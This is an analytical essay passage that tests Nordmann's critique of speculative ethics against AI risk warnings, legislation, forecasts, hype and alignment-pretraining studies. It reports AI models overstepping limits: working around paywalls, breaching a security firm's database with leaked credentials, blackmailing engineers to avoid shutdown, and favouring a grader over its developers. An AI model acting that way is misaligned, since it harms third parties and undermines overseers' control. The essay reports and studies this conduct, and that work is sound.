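These results fit Drexler's fear of systems that please people too well better than the idea of AI as a creature fighting for survival. But the late version of o3 satisfied its grader at other people's expense, and it is unclear what such a system would do without a grader. Ordinary training might not remove the tendency, because it has nothing to penalise when a reward-seeking system correctly guesses what the grader will reward.

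### What models did when something blocked them

Outside such experiments, the clearest evidence of goal-directed behaviour comes from AI companies' own reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

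People usually value this ability to change course. Someone who asks an assistant to find a document will want it to get past a broken link but not a paywall, and Claude failed to treat obstacles like the paywall as a reason to stop. Its goals in these cases were the tasks people had given it. Anthropic described the harm as minimal, and a list of examples can't show how often this happens.

Earlier incidents were more serious. In September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The cases involved seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials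 leaked from one of them to reach a security company's database.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. To check whether this belief explained its behaviour, Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from various points and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

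Separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute had similar results. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off in these tests too.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases as bad as the four in its September report and found none. Its researchers also found no sign in those four that a model had coordinated with others or pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise. The company was assessing its own products, although it has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation. If its account is right, the incidents support Drexler and Boudry's view that these systems lack lasting drives. They also show that a system can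 do real damage without such drives, because a model pursuing an assigned goal for 34 hours has enough time to break into someone else's database. Confining an agent to its task therefore gives little protection if the agent will harm outsiders to complete it.

A few results are harder to explain as models pursuing an assigned task too zealously. In 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models acted against a user's instructions for motives nobody had given them, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. These were test cases, and they don't show that a model keeps such a motive from one task to the next. Drexler's point about imitation may account for some of this behaviour. Claude had threatened to blackmail people in earlier tests, which Anthropic traced to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude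 blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. If so, the blackmail was a habit that developers could train away, as Drexler would expect, but they had to discover it first.

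## The critique's objections to reasoning, applied to AI

When an AI model breaks into a stranger's database, the law has to decide who is responsible. Long before any model could do this, Ian Pearson and others said that criminal law should hold machines responsible if they gained more agency. Nordmann listed this claim in 2007 as a case of foreshortening the conditional. We can now see whether machines gained that agency and whether criminal law holds them responsible.

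### Who answers for what a machine does

The "if" has largely come true, since AI agents work for hours without supervision and sometimes do things that neither developers nor users wanted. In November 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill to regulate the most advanced models. Sara Jacobs, one of the three, complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

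The predicted consequence has not come true. Under the draft, the company that developed the model would be liable, and nobody would prosecute the model. Other proposals also hold developers liable. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for US states that would let victims of a catastrophe claim compensation from a developer without proving negligence or a defect. These proposals extend the old idea that the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for the harm it does, even though a modern court would not try the animal.

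*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, comes closest to the earlier claim. It proposes making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. Anyone who wants to build AI that follows the law needs a way to tell when it has broken the law. Courts generally can't judge the actions of something without legal status, and AI systems have none. Under the proposal, a court could find that an AI had violated antitrust law, as it could for a person. But giving an AI a duty is different from punishing it, and no legislature has adopted the proposal.

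So the 2007 claim was right that machine agency would put pressure on the law, but wrong so far about what legislators would want to change. Even the liability of developers is unsettled. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made companies liable for harm caused by their AI. The law he signed a year later does not focus on liability and caps financial penalties at $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

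The example supports Nordmann more than it first appears to. Even though robots did gain agency, a lawyer who spent 2007 studying who should pay for unintended damage would have far more to offer Congress today than one who spent it drafting criminal penalties for robots. Waiting also worked tolerably well, since the incidents legislators are responding to did limited damage. It may work less well from now on. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is changing so quickly.

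The SAFE AI Act is also an example of preparing for an uncertain future without foreshortening, because a legislator can support the powers it would create without believing that anyone will need them. The draft would let a federal testing body limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models.

### Where the "if" still goes missing

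Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) drew on Nordmann's critique in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic work on AI and existential risk. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic publications, for work that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 items, or 188 without duplicates, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers that were mainly about the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to see how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what it assumed about society and resources.

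Many of the papers linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar states, and their authors tended to assume that AI would reach such states. Papers also moved from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that equals people at everything, without clearly defining it. This is a form of foreshortening, because it uses evidence about AI to support conclusions about AGI. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment and politics that any such system would depend on.

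Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible prospects that policymakers must prioritize. They recommend shifting attention from the worst imaginable consequences to the features AI would need for those consequences to follow. This recommendation is close to Nordmann's advice to examine the present conditions that determine whether an "if" can come true. They also offer questions for readers to ask of any such paper, including whether it assumes exponential growth and whether its authors gain from the attention.

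Some of the passages quoted in the critique are clear cases of foreshortening. One paper divides AI's effects into two periods, before and after machines become self-conscious, and then admits that people disagree about whether machines can be sentient. Other quotations are less damning. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues "that AI will lead to the permanent disempowerment" of humanity by 2100 at the latest. That sentence has no "if", but Dung presents it as the conclusion of an argument, so whether he has foreshortened anything depends on how well he supports his premises.

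The review also describes tendencies with words like "many" and rarely counts them, so a reader cannot tell whether a fault appears in 20 of the papers or in 60. Its search left out reports and forum posts, where people have made much of the case for AI risk. It therefore missed Carlsmith's 2021 report, which states every premise and gives each a probability. The search is also more than two years old and predates Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, which is largely about the economic and political conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing. The researchers had expected strict academic databases to select for careful argument. They have good evidence that peer review let weak reasoning through, but the best arguments about AI risk may lie outside their sample, and they acknowledge that the best criticism may too.

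Foreshortening also appears outside journals. In a recent call for standards to keep people in control of the future, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, began a sentence with "As we approach superintelligence". They may be right, but they are assuming that their company's current approach leads to superintelligence.

Headlines can also omit a speaker's conditions. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The title of Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, is "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". It keeps the "could" but omits the condition and the two-thirds chance that this will not happen.

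### Whether a number is enough

Giving a probability is one way to remind readers that a scenario is still an "if". *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the earlier complaint that stories of AI doom are unfalsifiable. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he thinks it about as likely to come after that year as before it.

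Readers of Erdil's forecast can't easily forget that he expects no such explosion in the next two years. They can also use the number to check any advice that comes with it, by asking whether the advice would still make sense in the 80% of cases without an explosion. Spending one's pension by 2029 would not make sense in those cases, but better security at AI companies probably would, because thieves want valuable models whether or not an explosion is coming.

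But neither man's number comes from a measured frequency. When a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about a fifth of the past days with that forecast. There is no such record for intelligence explosions. Measured trends in AI inform such estimates, but somebody still has to judge how far the trends will go and what would follow. Surveys also rest on judgement, averaged across many people. Several papers in the review cite one in which experts on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061.

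Bareis and colleagues object that figures like these carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make authors seem like experts who can calculate the future. This is a real danger, especially when a figure includes a decimal point. But the alternative is usually a word such as "plausible" or "likely", which rests on the same judgement and gives the reader less information about it. If Erdil and Kokotajlo had both called an explosion "a serious possibility", readers would not have known that they disagreed.

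A numerical forecast also lets readers use later events to judge the forecaster, though one event is only weak evidence. Erdil gave an 80% chance that no such AI would appear by the start of 2029, while Kokotajlo gave less than 50%. If none has appeared by then, a reader who had trusted them equally should favour Erdil by more than 1.6 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.5). If one has, the reader should favour Kokotajlo by more than 2.5 to 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.2). Their predictions for 2027 will give an earlier indication. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

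Stating an unmeasured probability therefore avoids foreshortening but doesn't provide the evidence the critique demands. The lack of evidence matters more when the conclusion is sensitive to the number. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan whichever of them is right, so their disagreement hardly affects that conclusion. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% might reasonably reject it, and the agreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo gives that person no reason to change the estimate.

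### What people can build

Nordmann rightly objects to confusing physical with technical possibility, but something that is only physically possible can become technically possible within twenty years. In 2007, Urquhart's example of a program that passes for a human in conversation existed only as a mathematical object. Chatbots now pass for people in many short exchanges because engineers found programs that were practical to run.

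The objection fails against warnings about present agents, because those agents already exist. The human brain shows that the ability of human experts is physically possible, and the rapid progress of existing models is evidence that engineers can produce at least much of that ability in AI systems.

The evidence is thinner for superintelligence. Nature provides no example of a mind that beats people at virtually everything. Computers already beat everyone at chess and a growing number of other tasks, so human ability is not a general limit, but this doesn't show how far beyond it people can build. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose article is one of the 81, disputes the usual account, in which machines keep improving until they exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He argues that research is becoming less productive, that hardware is improving more slowly, and that ever denser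 chips run into physical limits. He considers the claim extraordinary and wants "extraordinary evidence" for it.

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help. This is evidence against an early slowdown. But Thorstad doubts that self-reinforcing growth can last for long, and a single doubling of speed doesn't show that it can. Nordmann's objection still holds for superintelligence.

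### Who has to prove what

Nordmann complained that speculative ethics made doubters prove a future impossible. People who warn about current AI agents do not need to do this, because they can cite incidents that AI companies themselves have reported.

The temptation is stronger when the danger is further away. According to Bareis and colleagues, Yudkowsky has suggested that clear evidence of AGI may appear only within about two years of its arrival. If so, people who warn about AGI will have little evidence until shortly before it arrives, even if they are right. That would explain why they lack evidence, but it doesn't support their prediction, because anyone predicting a sudden catastrophe could say the same, including someone who worried about grey goo in 2004. Thorstad is right to leave the burden of proof with those who predict an intelligence explosion.

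Some of the new bills also put a burden of proof on AI developers. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. These demands differ from the reversal that Nordmann attacked, though critics might equate them. Pharmaceutical companies already have to provide evidence that a new drug is safe, and people don't compare drug regulators with creationists for requiring it. Nordmann was defending people who decline to prepare for an imaginary future, whereas AI developers have a real product, can test it and will profit from it.

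The bill that California's governor vetoed was closer to what Nordmann criticizes. Bareis and colleagues quote a description of the bill as covering models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A developer can't show that a model is safe before the model exists, but it can promise to test it.

### Questions without a standpoint

Nordmann's claim that questions about a transformed humanity can be unintelligible is the least relevant to warnings about AI, because people know what it would mean for a machine to shut down a hospital or for everyone to die.

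Nordmann's argument has more force against some of the ideas that accompany the warnings. In one paper in the review, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that because humans may go extinct, we might start thinking of humanoid robots as "heirs" that would carry on what is best in our species. Choosing what is best, and judging whether a robot has it, requires the standpoint that Nordmann said nobody has. His argument also applies to Carlsmith's last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. If people lived comfortably under machines that made all the important decisions, someone would have to judge how good that future was compared with the ones it replaced. A reader who accepts Nordmann's argument might conclude that nobody can make that judgment about a comfortable future, but that people can make it about extinction.

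"Superintelligence" is the kind of word Nordmann distrusted, because it only extends "smart" to "smarter". An AI that finds security flaws faster than any person is easy to understand, and testers can check whether one exists. The idea of an AI that exceeds people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice is much less clear, because there is no agreed scale for comparing mice, people and machines. Writers can avoid this problem by naming the tasks at which a system would have to excel, as Carlsmith does.

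### The tests at three levels of AI

The five tests drawn from Nordmann's account of reasonable foresight give different results for different kinds of AI. The table includes assemblers as they stood in 2004 for comparison.

| Test | Assemblers in 2004 | Present agents | Systems that match experts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a real trend that should continue | No | Yes for capability, little for harm | Partly | Little above human level |
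| No new capability or breakthrough needed | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Reason to think people can build it | Weak | Already built | Fairly strong | Limited |
| Evidence offered for the danger | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly indirect |
| Guides research that somebody pays for | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Warnings about present agents do well on every test, but they are the most modest. The recorded incidents involve stolen credentials and a breached database. Any argument from these incidents to human extinction must assume more capable systems, far more of them, or people who use them to cause a disaster.

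The most important doubt about systems that match human experts is whether present methods are enough to build them. Time horizons have grown quickly, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Even people who expect rapid progress think something is missing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends his expectation of superintelligence by 2030, which he calls "a wild claim", but he has also argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The warning passes Nordmann's second test if developers can supply those abilities by extending what they already do, but fails if they need a new idea from basic science, because nobody can say when one will come.

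Some of the gravest warnings, including Carlsmith's, require only this middle level of capability. To meet Nordmann's objections as far as possible, a warning of catastrophe should therefore assume only as much capability as its argument needs.

Superintelligence does worst of the three, and its column most resembles the one for assemblers. The trends help only a little, because a task that no human can do has no length on METR's scale of human working time. Epoch's index doesn't use human time, so it could in principle extend beyond human ability, but only if people keep writing harder tests and can recognise the right answers. A superintelligence is by definition a new capability, so a warning about it must fail the second test until one exists.

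The clearest difference from assemblers is in the last row. In 2004 almost nobody was paying for work on assemblers, while the heads of one of the largest AI companies now write as though superintelligence comes next. But passing this test doesn't make a vision plausible. A less obvious difference is that developers will probably build systems that match human experts before they build superintelligence, so people can watch for these first. Thorstad's case for early limits will look weaker if developers reach that level by extending present methods, but if progress stalls for years just short of it, both his case and the comparison with assemblers will look stronger.

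## The critique's objections about attention, hype and influence, applied to AI

A well-argued warning can still do harm if it draws attention away from more urgent problems or makes a company's product sound more impressive than it is. In the nanotechnology debate, Nordmann made the complaint about attention when he treated ethical concern as a scarce resource. He and Rip came close to the complaint about hype when they observed that promoters gain credibility from ethical debate. Critics now make both complaints about AI, and researchers have begun to test them.

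### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a discussion of the editorial, quotes their judgement that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If such narratives draw people's concern away from present risks, we would expect someone who has just read one to worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

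Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments from 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers took the headlines from real articles and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ.

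Depending on the study, all participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Probability by chance |
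|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
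| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose slightly, mostly by amounts that chance could explain, whereas they would have fallen if concern were running out. The seventh, how much immediate harms would matter, fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. That drop did not recur in the larger third study, where participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever headlines they had read.

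This is good evidence about opinions, but ratings don't show how people divide limited time. Someone can rate both dangers 9 out of 10 and still have only one free evening a week to campaign against either. The experiments also tested the effect of five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in citing the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

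People who want to mobilise the public have almost the opposite complaint. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction does not compete strongly with other issues for the public's concern, and this version of the scarcity objection fails for AI.

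### Money, lawmakers' time and the press

Nordmann's objection was about limited time and attention, which opinion surveys don't measure. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar replies that campaigning on one issue may help or hurt another, and that only evidence can settle which happens. There is much less evidence about the effects on money, lawmakers' time and press coverage than about the effects on opinion.

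In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the complaint as an explicit argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms by attracting investment and hype, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, letting companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer.

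Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing alarm. They add that donors kept funding AI ethics organisations, and that interest in the subject held steady or grew, judging by Google searches. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. But Swoboda and colleagues do not count the time the legislature spent debating and passing the vetoed bill.

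Press coverage is the hardest to judge. Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarming British headlines about AI often had existential themes, but this doesn't show what editors would have printed instead.

None of this evidence shows how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction. A newspaper that ran 100 stories about biased algorithms last year and 120 this year might have run 150 this year if nobody had mentioned extinction. Steady or growing attention rules out a collapse but not a loss of this kind. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, a person worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic text from their training data, while a person worried about superintelligence may think this useless.

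The two kinds of concern have also become harder to separate. The bills before Congress in 2026 respond partly to agents that have already broken into other companies' systems, so legislators working on the bills are addressing a present harm while preparing for a worse one. The objection is therefore unproven for money, lawmakers' time and the press. It is most persuasive when a critic can name what a warning has displaced, as Nordmann did with the electrodes that surgeons were already putting into patients' brains.

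### Whether warnings advertise the product

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that helps the people it criticises. The critic accepts a promoter's exaggerated account of what a technology can do, but presents it as a threat instead of a marvel. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, applies it to AI and describes talk of ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

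Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, warns campaigners against criti-hype about software that claims to read emotions from faces. A campaigner who asks only that the software treat every group fairly implies that a fair version would work. Sharma cites research disputing any uniform link between people's expressions and their feelings, and recommends first asking whether the software can work at all.

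Criti-hype is a mistake only if the promoter's claim is false. Someone who warns that AI agents can break into computers is repeating what AI companies have reported about their own products, but the warning is true. The charge of criti-hype is stronger against warnings that assume a company will build the superintelligence it plans.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people, but "deep hype" keeps investors excited for longer because it concerns a future so distant that nobody can check the promises. On this account, talk of extinction helps by letting investors present an enormous gamble as a duty to protect humanity. The argument rests on theory and statements by industry leaders, and the paper does not measure whether anyone invested more after hearing a warning. The claim that nobody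 can check the promises is also too strong, since researchers now measure AI's progress and some forecasters give dates.

The best evidence that warnings can make AI look more powerful comes from Hoes and Gilardi. In their study, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may want to restrict it rather than invest in it, so Swoboda and colleagues consider such warnings a risky strategy for a company.

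Lazar argues that a conditional statement about what would follow if AI gained some ability cannot plausibly feed hype, but other people may repeat the statement without its conditions, as in the headline about Christiano's one-in-three chance of a superintelligence within a year. So the accusation that warnings help to sell AI is plausible but unproven. Vinsel's idea is more useful as advice to check whether an ability exists before describing what it would do to the world.

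### Who warns and who profits

Nanomaterials researchers had good reasons to disown grey goo. *From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) describes how promoters of a new technology tell investors that it is completely new and tell worried citizens that it is nothing unusual. Nanotechnology's promoters had to make large claims to win funding, but they also remembered the trouble over genetically modified crops and wanted to keep the public on their side. Grey goo could only frighten people, and it didn't help researchers win grants for products such as better coatings.

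Some of the people who sell AI also warn about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The chief executives of leading AI companies and many academics signed it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products.

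A seller's warning about its own product can be an honest admission or a form of advertising. A car maker that calls its new model too fast for ordinary drivers is advertising the car's speed, whereas one that admits its brakes can fail is probably telling the truth, because the admission loses it sales.

Events in November 2026 gave some support to both readings. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Critics of hype make much the same complaint, but this one came from an organisation that takes the danger seriously, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Because the warning gave investors a reason to stay away, it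 was poor advertising. Some signers may not share the fear, though. They included people who want AI to advance faster, as well as the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had once responded to worries about a doomsday computer by advising people not to build one.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A company that used fear only to sell its products would have little reason to delay them.

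But the sacrifice may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments continue during the delay. A reputation for caution also benefits a company that is about to sell shares.

None of this shows whether the danger is real. Nanomaterials researchers had a selfish reason to dismiss grey goo, and they may well have been right. An AI executive who warns of danger may be sincere but mistaken, or right while profiting from the fear. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from outside the companies, such as tests by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

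### What ethicists can change

Speculation about AI may achieve more than speculation about nanotechnology could. Lazar thinks ethicists could do little about nanotechnology, cloning or medicine except advise on whether research or a treatment should go ahead. They could not adjust a new drug's side effects to suit human values. But the designers of an AI agent can decide what it may do without permission, and they base such decisions on how they expect the agent to affect society. Ethicists can also propose good AI applications that nobody has thought of building.

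Lazar gives the example of software that helps make decisions about people. Researchers showed early on that careless use of it would discriminate against minorities, and they proposed remedies and opposed some uses altogether. Lazar credits them with keeping the harm so far smaller than a reader of their work might have feared. But the harm would also be smaller than expected if the fears had been exaggerated. And these researchers could test their predictions on existing software, so their success is a better argument for looking slightly ahead than for speculating about superintelligence.

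Speculation did have some influence on nanotechnology. Drexler and Phoenix proposed factories without free-living replicators partly in answer to fears of grey goo. Their design existed only on paper, however, so philosophers who disagreed with it had no machine to improve. Lazar is right that ethicists have more to work on in AI, where the systems exist, but developers can ignore even a good argument unless a law or their customers make them listen.

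### Models that learn from what people write about them

AI developers train language models on large amounts of text, including novels about murderous computers, newspaper columns about extinction and research papers on how AI might deceive people. Drexler has pointed out that models can imitate the human desires expressed in their training text. They might also imitate the fictional and predicted AI systems described there.

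A warning about AI could in principle help to fulfil itself without any person believing it. Nanotechnology had no equivalent, since publishing *Engines of Creation* would not have made a replicator behave any worse. Even Moore's law could help to fulfil itself only through the engineers who worked towards it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several versions of a language model from scratch and varying the training text about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more versions received ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems misbehaved for one version and behaved well for the other.

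The researchers then asked each version 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI that wanted to survive or gain power. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The questions were divided into two sets, and the artificial documents covered the situations in only one of them.

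| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect extended to situations the documents had not covered. Extra misbehaviour made a small difference to the first set of questions and none to the second. Removing discussion of AI helped more, but the filter removed ordinary articles about AI as well as warnings and stories about evil robots, so the result does not show how much the warnings contributed.

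Tice and colleagues trained their models further, as companies do before release, and then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version with extra misbehaviour also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to train away.

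The models were small, and the researchers could afford to train only one of each kind. The further training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading companies use. Choosing between two written answers is also much simpler than working for hours with real tools.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers who were about to shut them down. The researchers trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

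Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect AI to behave badly. A model misbehaved more when the AI in a test was not named Claude, which suggests that it was falling back on general expectations about AI. But good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories had not caused it, just as a drug can relieve an illness that was not caused by lacking the drug. The researchers also found a more ordinary gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the test gave Claude tools and a job to do.

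These experiments are a poor reason to stop publishing warnings, because developers choose what to train their models on and can add good examples late. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of the initial training, 15% of the finished model's answers were misaligned, compared with 13% when they added them throughout. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

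Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so text about the danger can apparently be useful. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor their models may be an exception, because a model could use them to tell when it is being watched. Developers can leave those accounts out of the training data without keeping them from human readers.

### Attention to the present

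Nordmann also proposed studying present technology and the visions that guide it. Shelley-Egan and De Jong call this "standing in the present". From 2006 to 2009, Shelley-Egan worked on a European project about the ethics of nanotechnology. Both researchers now study quantum technology, which they think is at roughly the stage nanotechnology had reached in the 2000s.

Quantum technology shows how speculation can misdirect attention. Quantum sensors already work, and people are exploring their use in medical imaging, navigation and the detection of underground objects. Large quantum computers are still at an early stage, yet most discussion of the technology's effects on society is about them. Shelley-Egan and De Jong also doubt that the technology raises entirely new ethical questions. They expect it mostly to intensify old ones. For example, a quantum computer that could break today's codes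 would make existing questions about privacy and security more pressing.

They consider the debate about AI better grounded because it includes real applications and incidents as well as speculation about general intelligence. Nordmann's positive advice, to attend to the present, is therefore easier to follow for AI. In nanotechnology, following it meant turning from runaway machines to new materials, but someone who studies only present AI will still find agents that broke into a real database and a model that sided with its grader against its developers. These are small examples of what people fear from more capable systems, and researchers can investigate them now.

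Shelley-Egan and De Jong warn of an opposite mistake, the "nothing-new trap", in which people dismiss a development as a repeat of past concerns. Ignoring evidence about AI because fears about grey goo did not come true is an example.

The nanotechnology project's researchers also reached a conclusion that complicates Maynard and Dudley's advice to involve the public in AI as early as nanotechnology did. They thought that in much of the public discussion of nanotechnology, everyone could give an opinion because no decision would follow that left anyone worse off. Such a discussion was unlikely to bring out an objection serious enough to stop a project. Public involvement in AI would avoid this weakness if it informed decisions with such consequences, such as whether a developer must pay for the damage its agents do.

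Even superintelligence can be a present-day issue, because companies already use the idea to attract money. Lazar suggests asking any company that aims to build a safe superintelligence how citizens would control it. The system might do exactly what its makers intended and still leave people with no say over their own future. A company can answer Lazar's question now, whether or not anyone ever builds the system.
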